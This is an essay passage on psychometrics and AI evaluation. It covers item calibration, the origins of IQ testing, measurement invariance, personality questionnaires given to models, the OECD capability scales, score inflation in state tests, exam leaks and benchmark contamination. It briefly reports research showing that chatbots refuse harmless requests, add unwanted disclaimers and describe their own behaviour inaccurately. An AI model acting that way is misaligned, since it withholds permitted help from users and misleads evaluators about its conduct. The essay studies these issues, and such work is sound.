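The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with 75% for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone. They agree partly because both measures rise over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A harder test would be to use the capability scores to predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer horizon.

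### Related models and related items

Calibration assumes that test-takers are independent, but language models often are not, because developers release several versions of one system and hobbyists upload thousands of slightly retrained copies. Suppose 3,000 models form 30 families of 100, and surprising successes and failures on an item have a correlation of 0.5 within each family. Together, the models provide only as much information about the item's difficulty as 3,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 59, independent models. An analyst who treats all 3,000 as independent will be far too confident in the difficulty estimate.

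Relatedness also affects what an ability score means. Zhuang and colleagues explain that a score of 1.6 is 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the population used for calibration. That population is a norm group, as in the dispute over GPT-4's bar percentile. On a public leaderboard, the group's average depends on which models people happened to upload.

The checks so far are moderately reassuring. Land and Bikel excluded any pair of models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* left out each developer's models in turn, from a pool of 122, and the difficulty and discrimination of MMLU-Pro items stayed fairly stable. Li and colleagues held back all 321 models of the Mixtral family when calibrating ARC, a school science test. At the strictest setting, estimates of the family's full scores were off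 by 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for a random selection of models. Item values therefore carry over to an unfamiliar family, with some loss.

Items can also be related to one another. *AI Cartography* (2026) defines the standard requirement, local independence, which means that once we know a test-taker's ability, the answer to one item gives no further information about the answer to another. Four questions about the same passage usually violate it, because someone who misreads the passage may get all four wrong. An AI model that keeps no memory between questions can violate it too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that the requirement has nothing to do with memory between items. Two questions can violate it just by depending on the same obscure theorem.

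If items come in groups of four with a leftover correlation of 0.3, the true error variance is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times the calculated one. The standard error is then about 1.4 times as large, so an adaptive test would stop too early. ATLAS may have this problem. With a standard error of 0.1 and normally distributed errors, the average absolute error should be about 0.08. It was 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag. Related items could be the cause, but so could errors in the calibrated item values or differences between the two ways of estimating ability.

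To deal with related questions, examination boards treat all the questions on one passage as a single larger item, called a testlet. For benchmarks without obvious passages, *AI Cartography* uses a statistical test to find pairs of items that remain associated after accounting for ability. The evaluator can then merge the two items or drop one.

### One ability or several

A single number can summarize a model's ability only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which they are to a surprising degree. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, though the spread of release dates inflates all three figures. When Hofmann and colleagues estimated several abilities for each model instead of one, their results got worse.

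Ho and colleagues nevertheless admit that the assumption of a single capability is false, but defend it as the simplest place to start. Their prediction errors differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI joked about this pattern in the title of a post, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is excellent in its field.

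The strongest evidence for several abilities rather than one comes from *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. It estimates four skills, which the lab calls fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than a single scale did. However, the data included groups of people as well as models. Most people solve visual puzzles easily and do badly on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale could have fit both groups well. The four-skill version's advantage would probably be smaller if the data covered only models.

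The four skills also depend on assumptions the lab had to add. Without them, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills, because only 6% of the possible scores existed. The lab required experts to be at least as good as ordinary people at everything and expected each new release in a model family to improve on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

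One benchmark can also measure several abilities. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found four main dimensions in MMLU-Pro, which seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or recall, more than school subjects. GPT-5 helped to name the dimensions, so the labels are tentative. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places each model and each item on a map without naming skills. A model is more likely to answer nearby items correctly than its overall ability would suggest.

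These findings conflict less than they seem to. Results from a hundred models on one benchmark may be too little data to estimate several abilities for each model, so a single scale predicts better even if performance really depends on several abilities. A single scale is good enough for plotting ten years of progress, but a hospital choosing between two models of similar overall rank would learn more from their results on clinical items.

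### Models beyond the calibrated range

Admissions tests change slowly because each year's applicants resemble the last year's, so an item calibrated in one year usually suits the next. A new AI model, however, may be better than every model in the calibration set, and then the test has few items that can measure it well. For a model three units above the hardest items on the ability scale, an item with discrimination a = 1.5 has an information value of only 0.024. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take about 450 such items, compared with 20 at the right difficulty. If the model answers everything correctly, its answers alone set no upper limit on its ability, so any estimate depends on the analyst's prior assumptions.

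Li and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They calibrated ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and applied the calibration to 322 later ones. At the strictest setting, the average error in estimated ability rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126. That is tolerable, but the later models came from the same public leaderboard, and many were probably no better than the earlier ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model far ahead of the field.

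New benchmarks have the opposite problem, since no model does well on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. METR's scale has a different problem, a lack of long tasks, which METR blamed for the high upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the interval went from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Longer tasks would fix that, but somebody has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes a person.

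Testing companies maintain their scales by trying out new items, unscored, on current candidates alongside items of known difficulty. AI evaluators can copy this by adding harder benchmarks while older models still overlap with newer ones. They could also try to predict an item's difficulty from its text before anyone answers it. Truong and colleagues cite a study of reading questions for American schoolchildren in which such predictions correlated at 0.77 with measured difficulty. Nobody has shown that this works for long, open-ended tasks, which evaluators most need for the strongest models.

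## Intelligence and personality tests given to people and to models

The difficulty values in an item bank are estimated from the answers of one group of people or models, and may be wrong for others. Psychologists learned this during a long dispute over intelligence tests. AI researchers are now having a similar dispute, because models take the same tests and nobody is sure that their scores mean what a person's would.

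### From Binet's scale to the Army tests

In 1904 the French education ministry wanted a way to identify children who needed special teaching. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon responded the next year with 30 short tasks in order of difficulty, ranging from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words. In 1908 they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them. An eight-year-old who got no further than the tasks for six-year-olds had a "mental age" of six. The German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman of Stanford University multiplied the result by 100, which gives this eight-year-old an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 6/8 × 100 = 75.

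Terman standardised his 1916 version on about 1,000 Californian children, moving tasks to higher or lower age levels until the average child of each age had an IQ close to 100. The children were all American-born, and nearly all had western European ancestors. A score of 100 therefore meant that a child was average among children like these.

The US Army's tests of 1917 had to be given to large groups of men at once. Robert Yerkes and his team wrote one paper, Alpha, for recruits who could read English, and another, Beta, with pictures and mimed instructions for those who could not. Examiners in every camp gave the same commands and kept the same time limits. But a clever recruit from a Sicilian village could easily fail some of the questions. In Alpha, recruits had to say whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product (it is a cooking fat), and one Beta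 drawing showed a tennis court without a net.

Carl Brigham, who later led the work on the first SAT, argued in 1923 that the Army results showed inborn differences between national groups. In his own figures, immigrants scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States. He concluded that recent arrivals came from poorer stock, though a simpler explanation is that people learn a country's language and customs by living there. In 1924 Horace Mann Bond, a Black American educator, pointed out that Black recruits from several northern states had outscored white recruits from several southern states, where the schools were worse. Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930.

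Intelligence tests measure something lasting about a person. When Ian Deary and colleagues gave a group of Scots at 77 the same test they had taken at 11, their scores at the two ages correlated at 0.63. But schooling also affects scores: Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people in 2018 and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. So a gap between two pupils from the same classroom is some evidence about ability, but schooling could explain a gap between groups who were educated differently.

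### Items that work differently across groups

By the 1970s the dispute had reached American courts. In 1979 a federal judge in California barred schools from using IQ tests to place Black children in special classes. A year later a judge in Chicago read the questions himself, found only nine of them suspect, and let the schools keep using the tests.

Reading the questions is a poor way to find biased ones. Critics often cited an item that asks what a child should do if a much smaller child starts a fight, because they thought Black children might learn a different answer at home. When Frank Miele checked children's answers in 1979, he found that, relative to the rest of the test, the item was slightly easier for Black children than for white children.

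Comparing groups' raw success rates is also misleading. In 1984 the Educational Testing Service settled a lawsuit over an Illinois insurance licensing exam by agreeing to prefer items on which Black and white candidates' success rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. Suppose that 80% of well-prepared candidates and 40% of badly prepared ones get an item right, whatever their group. If three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B are well prepared, the success rates are 70% and 50%. The rule would count against this item, although equally prepared people do equally well on it. Dropping the item would hide the difference in preparation and might remove something the job requires from the exam.

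In the 1980s, Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer of the Educational Testing Service adapted a better method from epidemiology. It compares only candidates with the same total score. If 80% of group A's candidates with 30 points get an item right, but only 60% of group B's do, the odds of success are 4 to 1 in group A and 1.5 to 1 in group B, a ratio of 2.7. The analyst averages these ratios over all score levels. An average far from 1 is called differential item functioning, and one of 2.7 would put the item in the service's worst category. Reviewers then look for the cause, because the statistic alone doesn't show that the item is unfair. Group B may have had less teaching on that topic.

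The method matches candidates by their total score on the same test, so if every item is too hard for one group by the same amount, the matched candidates will perform alike on each item and the method will miss the problem.

### How two equal scores can mean different things

Measurement invariance extends this check from one item to the relation between a whole test and the trait behind it. For a questionnaire item, psychologists often use the model

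X = α + λξ + ε.

X is the observed score and ξ is the person's level of the trait, which nobody can observe. The loading λ is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept α is the expected score when the trait is at zero, and ε is random error.

Suppose two test-takers from different groups both score 2, and the error is zero. In the first group α = 0 and λ = 1, so 2 = 0 + 1 × ξ and the trait level is 2. In the second group α = 1.6 and λ = 0.4, so 2 = 1.6 + 0.4 × ξ and the trait level is (2 − 1.6)/0.4 = 1. The first test-taker has one more unit of the trait despite the identical score. An extra unit of the trait also raises the score by a whole point in the first group but by only 0.4 in the second.

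In 1993 William Meredith wrote the general condition as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where F is the distribution of the answers X, ξ is the trait level and g is the group. This means that test-takers with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. A weaker version requires only equal loadings, which lets a researcher compare how the trait relates to other variables in each group. Comparing the groups' averages requires equal intercepts as well.

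Invariance can fail even between generations in one country. Average IQ scores in rich countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined several of these rises and found that the tests were not invariant over time. People born later had gained more on some subtests than a general rise in ability would predict. If two generations can't be compared directly on an intelligence test, comparisons between people and language models need at least as much checking.

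### Personality questionnaires given to models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025, revised 2026) that almost nobody has done this checking. They compare giving human tests to models with strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They think a model's score on a human test can mislead in two ways. The loadings and intercepts come from a human population to which the model doesn't belong, and the trait itself may make no sense for a model, since theories of personality summarise how people with bodies and social lives differ from one another.

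Studies that find a model's average personality scores "human-like" are particularly vulnerable, because a model can get such scores by giving the same answer to every question. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the normally worded items and 2 on the reversed ones, because the scoring flips them. If half the items are reversed, its average is 3. In one reference sample, human averages on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's average falls within the human range.

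Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the test-taker "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. In GPT-4's answers it was 0.25, hardly more than its loading on neuroticism, 0.24. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of the variation that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item and 6% in GPT-4's.

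The experiment is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The human loading comes from differences between 470 people, but the 100 runs of GPT-4 are more like one person filling in the form 100 times. A person who did that might not reproduce the usual pattern either. On 18 of the 60 items, GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run, so the researchers had to leave those items out of the analysis. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating one model as a population is disputable. They report that earlier versions of the experiment, in which the model played different characters to make its answers more varied, did not find invariance either. The model they used dates from 2023.

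Their conclusion is easier to defend than their experiment, because whoever claims that a model has a human trait must prove it. But nobody knows what would count as proof. A test of invariance needs a sample from a population, and it isn't clear whether that population consists of models, runs of one model or the characters a model can play.

### What models report about themselves and what they do

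Another test is whether the answers predict behaviour, regardless of their structure. The sexism and racism questionnaires that Jung and colleagues gave to models failed this test, although some internal checks were encouraging. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as is true of people. But when the team reversed the order of the answer options, Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale.

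The mismatch probably arises because a blunt statement about women triggers a model's trained caution, while a request for a reference letter does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous". Counting such words is a narrow measure of sexism, and with 16 models, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.26. The study therefore provides little evidence about the exact strength of the relation, but it gives no support for clearing a model for use because it disagreed with sexist statements.

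It also leaves open whether the fault lies in human concepts or in asking models to describe themselves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to separate the two. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. He found five traits in the answers, and the same traits reappeared when he split the data in half. He then collected 2,500 answers to everyday requests. People rated a sample of these for the same traits, and three AI judges rated all of them.

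| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of AI judges with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings can't explain a correlation this low. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at up to √0.62, or about 0.79. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but the raters put it slightly above average. Self-reports were most accurate for verbosity, but even these hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

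This is a preprint by one independent researcher, with 25 models and 20 requests, and the interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Still, it exposes a gap in the remedy that Sühr and colleagues propose, because a questionnaire can be specific to AI and pass every internal consistency check yet fail to predict behaviour. Contreras also found that models' self-reports of responsiveness agreed better with the AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). The difference only just reached statistical significance, but a developer who checked such a questionnaire against AI judges alone might well have trusted it.

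### Whether hard items for people are hard for models

None of this evidence concerns ability. A personality item has no right answer, so its score means nothing unless it reflects a trait. By contrast, a model that subtracts fractions correctly has done the task, whatever process it used, though it may not understand arithmetic as a pupil does.

Jeremy Roschelle, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, explains why the statistics of human exams don't support that step. Test builders keep only the items that separate stronger from weaker people, and nobody has shown that those items separate deep from shallow AI systems. He compares ChatGPT to a housepainter he met who had learned a lot of physics from encyclopedias but could not have traced an answer back to first principles as a physicist would.

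Item selection also removes questions about things everyone can do, because they don't distinguish one person from another. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gives an example in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*. A program might answer a New York school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but be unable to say whether you can fold a watermelon. Good models no longer make many of the blunders Davis listed around 2021, but human exams still leave out whatever test builders could take for granted in people.

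Direct comparisons of item difficulty for people and models give mixed results. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that use models as stand-ins for students, in the hope of calibrating new questions cheaply. In one study, GPT-3.5 put the items in nearly the same order of difficulty as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but the typical error in its difficulty values was 1.90, even though the items' difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. The agreement on order also varies widely from subject to subject.

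Better models can be worse stand-ins for human test-takers because they make too few mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used 15 fraction-subtraction questions that 536 American pupils had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to predict a typical pupil's answers, the question difficulties estimated from its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the real ones. They then told it which of five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, each imaginary pupil had mastered. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the skills were chosen at random and to 0.90 when they matched the proportions found among the real pupils.

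That was the best result among eight set-ups, and it came from a small data set that researchers have used for decades. The last step needed the human data that the method is meant to replace. The result is also evidence about how well a model can imitate pupils, since a model that can act out the mistakes of a pupil who never learned to borrow in subtraction has no difficulty with borrowing itself.

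Models also tend to misjudge what people find hard. A study cited by Zhou and colleagues found that ten models underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5.4 on a large reading and writing test, where every model struggled to recognise the hard items. A publisher who relied on these underestimates would set exams that were too hard. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) also raises the worry that a model may apply one notion of difficulty to every group of students.

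The same pattern in test scores can have different causes in people and in models. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate, and many psychologists take this as evidence of general intelligence. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar general factor among 591 language models in 2024, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or acquired expertise. Sühr and colleagues suggest that such a factor may largely reflect model size and the amount of training data. Brigham faced the same problem in interpreting scores, but AI researchers can do something he could not, which is to train two copies of a model on different material and compare their scores.

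### How the OECD tried to rate AI with human tests

The largest official attempt to measure AI on human scales comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that also runs the PISA tests for 15-year-olds. It began with its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy and numeracy. In 2016 and 2021, it asked computer scientists to judge whether current AI could answer the survey's questions. At the time, no single system could have taken the whole test.

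The 2021 panel judged that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57% to 88% in numeracy, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The experts disagreed more about numeracy, partly because some pictured one general system and others a set of narrow programs, each built for one kind of question. They also predicted that AI would solve both tests completely by 2026, according to Media & Learning's *OECD report warns of education falling behind technology in new publication*. A third study used science questions from PISA.

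School-type questions cover only a small part of working life, so the OECD turned to vocational exams. Mila Staneva describes how it chose 13 tasks from six occupations, using German final examinations for apprentices and American certification and licensing exams. These tasks were much harder to rate because, according to Margarita Kalamova, they mixed several abilities, often involved physical work in untidy surroundings, and were unfamiliar to the computer scientists who judged them. A machine learning expert who knows roughly what a program can read may still have little idea what a practical nursing task demands.

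In June 2025 the programme released a trial version of its own scales, nine indicators that more than 50 experts had developed over five years (*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, 2025). They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, and the top one is full human equivalence. A system reaches a level if it can accurately and consistently do the things described there. The OECD placed the AI of the time at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The team also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the release, according to the *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*.

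The level descriptions improve on a percentile because they specify what a system does. But their headings still come from human psychology, and a scale that ends at human equivalence has no obvious place for a system that is superhuman at recall but clumsy at handling a cup. Committee ratings also go out of date quickly. The team's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping them up to date as a priority for 2026.

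*The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (2026) compares the indicators with what occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs came out closest to current AI. The OECD cautions that the real effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and how firms reorganise. Davis had made a similar point about typists. Word processors replaced most of them even though they could not feed paper into a machine, and the test used for typists, which measures speed and errors per page, is useless for judging a word processor.

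### Passing a task without having the trait

Davis supplies much of a good reply to Sühr and colleagues. He thinks the most reliable test of an AI system measures how well it does a well-defined task in a particular workplace. Suppose a hospital gives a program 400 past X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and the program gets 380 right. Its success rate is 95%, with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The hospital isn't inferring a hidden trait, so it needs no theory of radiological talent and doesn't have to establish measurement invariance. The X-rays only have to resemble the ones the program will see in use. Davis would add flawed images and patients with a second, unusual condition to the test.

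A human exam can serve in the same way if its items are pieces of the work. People pay to have a dose calculated or a circuit wired to code, so it is useful to know whether a model can do these tasks. The reply is much weaker for an intelligence test, because nobody needs completed pattern puzzles and we learn little from the score if it doesn't measure a trait. The reply fails altogether for a personality questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they don't object to ranking models by their benchmark results, only to calling the result a measurement of intelligence.

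The human pass mark doesn't carry over to models even from a vocational exam, because it assumes that candidates have abilities the exam doesn't test. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. No bar exam checks whether candidates invent precedents, because law graduates rarely do. Anyone who gives a model such an exam has to add their own test for this.

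## School accountability tests and what high stakes do to scores

The tests in the earlier sections judge the person or model that takes them, but in the 1990s several American states began to judge schools by their pupils' scores. A teacher could gain a bonus or lose a job because of those scores. Scores in some of these states rose very fast. Part of the rise was score inflation, meaning that scores rose more than pupils' knowledge of the subject. AI benchmarks can have the same problem, because a high score helps a developer sell a model and the developer chooses what the model is trained on.

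### State tests and a national check

Researchers can't tell from a single test how much of a rise in scores is inflation, so they look for a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for. In the United States they usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of samples of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the survey can cover much more of a subject than an ordinary test. No school gains or loses anything from its results.

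Kentucky introduced its own test, KIRIS, in 1992 and promised money to schools whose scores improved enough. In a 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the improvement was real learning. In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the scores also counted in evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared four years of TAAS gains with NAEP gains.

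Both teams measured gains in standard deviations, so that they could compare tests with different scales. These are their results for fourth-grade pupils, who are nine or ten years old:

| State, subject and years | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, reading, 1992–1994 | about 0.75 | none |
| Kentucky, mathematics, 1992–1996 | about 0.6 | about 0.17 |
| Texas, reading, 1994–1998, white pupils | 0.31 | 0.13 |
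| Texas, reading, 1994–1998, Black and Hispanic pupils | up to 0.49 | 0.15 |

A gain of 0.49 moves a median pupil up to the 69th percentile of the earlier scores, and a gain of 0.15 only to the 56th. If the NAEP gain reflects the real improvement, more than half of the Texas reading gain was inflation. Kentucky's scores inflated at least as much as those in Texas, which is more surprising because KIRIS relied mainly on written answers and portfolios, while the Texas test was mostly multiple-choice. Reformers had hoped that a test like KIRIS would be worth teaching to.

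Some of the progress in Texas was real. Fourth-grade NAEP mathematics scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the country as a whole. In the other comparisons, Texas's gains were close to the national ones. Between fourth and eighth grade, white pupils gained 56 NAEP points in mathematics in Texas and 54 nationally, and Black pupils gained 50 in both. The reading gap between white and Black fourth-graders also differed between the two tests. On NAEP it was one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than before, while on TAAS it was about half as large and shrinking.

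A smaller study had made Klein and colleagues suspicious. They gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average in TAAS mathematics had a correlation of only 0.02 with its average on another mathematics test. With 20 schools, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between this correlation and the others. However, the schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

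Defenders of state tests argued that these tests follow the state's curriculum, so when teachers teach it well, scores should rise more than on a national test. That is a fair point, but reading in Texas seems unlikely to differ enough from reading elsewhere to explain a threefold difference. Defenders also argued that pupils may try less hard on NAEP because nothing depends on their scores. But if pupils made equally little effort in both years, this would not affect the gain.

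Changes in who takes the test are a more serious problem, and they can affect the national survey too. When Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose in 1998, critics wondered whether they had risen only because the state left out more pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken Kentucky's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The US Department of Education accepted this conclusion.

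The Texas findings also became an election issue because Governor George W. Bush was running for president. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that an earlier RAND report had praised the state's NAEP gains, and that the critical one came out two weeks before the vote. The reports conflict less than the headlines suggested, because a state can do better than others and still have inflated scores on its own test. The first report compared states after adjusting for pupils' family backgrounds, and the second examined whether Texas's own test exaggerated its progress.

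The doubts affected policy in Kentucky. According to Education Week (1998), a review for the state legislature recommended changes to KIRIS that would have made teachers wait at least two more years for their rewards. The legislature replaced the test later that year.

### Learning, coaching and cheating

Scores can rise because pupils learn more of the subject, teachers coach them for the test, or someone cheats. Coaching is the hardest of these to judge, since it involves real teaching.

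Suppose a subject consists of 100 skills and the state test always draws on the same 40. Pupils have mastered half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones. Without breaking any rules, their school then moves lessons from the untested skills to the tested ones, and pupils now know 70% of the tested skills and 45% of the rest. Their test score has risen from 50% to 70%, but their knowledge of the whole subject has risen only from 50% to 55% (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 45). So 15 of the 20 points gained on the test are inflation.

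Texas made such coaching easy. The state published the questions after each sitting, and each year's new test had much the same kinds of question, wording and diagrams as the last. Some schools hired contractors to prepare pupils for the test.

An earlier study by Koretz and colleagues (1991) shows how specific the gains from coaching can be. When a large school district changed to a different commercial test, third-grade mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, then returned to their old level within four years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the test the district had dropped. Their scores were about half a year lower on it, so performance had improved on the new test while declining on the old one.

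Cheating leaves different traces from coaching. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's results for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave identical runs of answers. In 2003 they estimated that teachers or administrators had cheated in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. In Atlanta, investigators looked for unusually many erased and corrected answers, and reported in 2011 that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. A second test like NAEP would reveal the inflation in such schools, but not whether coaching or cheating had caused it.

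### Campbell's law and its critics

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, predicted much of this in the 1970s. His rule, now called Campbell's law, is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a company in Texarkana that was paid according to pupils' test scores and taught the pupils the answers.

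The evidence is stronger for the first part of the law than for the second. Numbers with high stakes attached to them usually do become less trustworthy, but the record is mixed on whether schools get worse at teaching, as the second part implies. Thomas Dee and Jacob compared states that already had accountability systems with states that had to adopt one under the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002. In 2011 they estimated that the act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by roughly 0.2 standard deviations but had no clear effect on reading. Coaching for state tests can't easily explain the mathematics gain, since it appeared on NAEP.

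In a 2016 study, David Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils into adulthood. Pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating later completed more college and earned slightly more. Schools with a chance of a better rating moved more low-scoring pupils into special education, which kept their scores from counting, and those pupils did worse as adults. Whether the tests helped or harmed pupils therefore depended on what their school stood to gain or lose. Campbell's law is best read as a warning to check the number against something else. It can't predict how large the distortion will be or whether the pressure will do more harm than good.

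### How examination boards protect their questions

School tests of the 1990s were poorly protected because teachers gave them to their own pupils. Licensing boards are stricter. They test candidates in guarded centres, keep their questions in a secret bank, and limit how often they use each question.

A small leak can compromise much of such an item bank. Suppose the bank holds 400 items and each candidate gets 40 of them at random. Fifty candidates each memorise five items and share them online. If they memorise items at random, some will overlap, and the expected number of different items on their list is 400 × (1 − (399/400)²⁵⁰), or about 186. A later candidate who studies the list will, on average, have already seen about 19 of their 40 questions. Boards reduce the damage by enlarging the bank, retiring items and dividing them between test dates.

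They also look for improbable matches between candidates' answers. Two good candidates will share many correct answers, so shared wrong answers are much more informative. Suppose two candidates both got the same 20 four-option items wrong, and chose the same wrong option on 18 of them. If the three wrong options are equally tempting, two people working alone match on each item with probability 1/3, and the chance of 18 or more matches is about 1 in 4 million. If some wrong options are so tempting that the chance of a match on each item is 1/2, the chance of 18 or more rises to about 1 in 5,000. The analyst therefore has to know how popular each wrong answer is.

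Even a result that only 1 in 5,000 innocent pairs would produce is far too weak as evidence of copying. A group of 1,000 candidates contains 499,500 pairs, so about 100 innocent pairs would look that suspicious. Boards that search whole populations for copying therefore set extreme limits.

The largest recent case concerns American medical licensing. In January, USMLE (2024) announced that it had found a pattern of anomalous performance associated with Nepal, which can indicate that candidates had seen secret questions beforehand. It invalidated the doctors' scores and told them to retake the examinations. MDedge reported that this affected 832 medical graduates.

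The board's standard of proof was partly statistical. According to NBME's *United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Policies and Procedures* (2024), every flagged result had irregularities that would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 million cases under normal conditions. At that rate, a million honest results would produce only 0.01 false alarms on average, so chance is a very unlikely explanation if the calculation is right. But the calculation can't show whether a candidate bought stolen questions or revised from notes without knowing where they came from.

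To deal with this, NBME may cancel a result if it has a good-faith reason to doubt that the result measures competence, and it brings any charge of misconduct in a separate process. The doctors could retake each cancelled examination once for free. Those who failed would have to wait three years to try again, and a second failure would bar them permanently.

Two of the doctors sued, alleging discrimination against Nepalis. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to restore the scores while the case continued, reasoning that unqualified doctors might otherwise treat patients. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that he dismissed the suit in January 2025 because the doctors had signed forms giving up their claims and had not stated a valid claim of discrimination anyway. The dismissal did not settle whether any of them had cheated.

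### How test questions get into a model

AI developers train language models on text copied from much of the public internet, so benchmark questions can end up in the training data without anyone intending it. This happens most simply when a developer copies the web page where researchers posted the test. Removing that page is not enough, because people also discuss the questions on forums, translate them, and publish solutions. Some benchmarks are built from material that was already public, so the answers were online before the test existed.

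Benchmark authors can put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files so that developers can find and remove every document that contains it. A canary works only if people who copy the questions also copy the string and developers filter for it.

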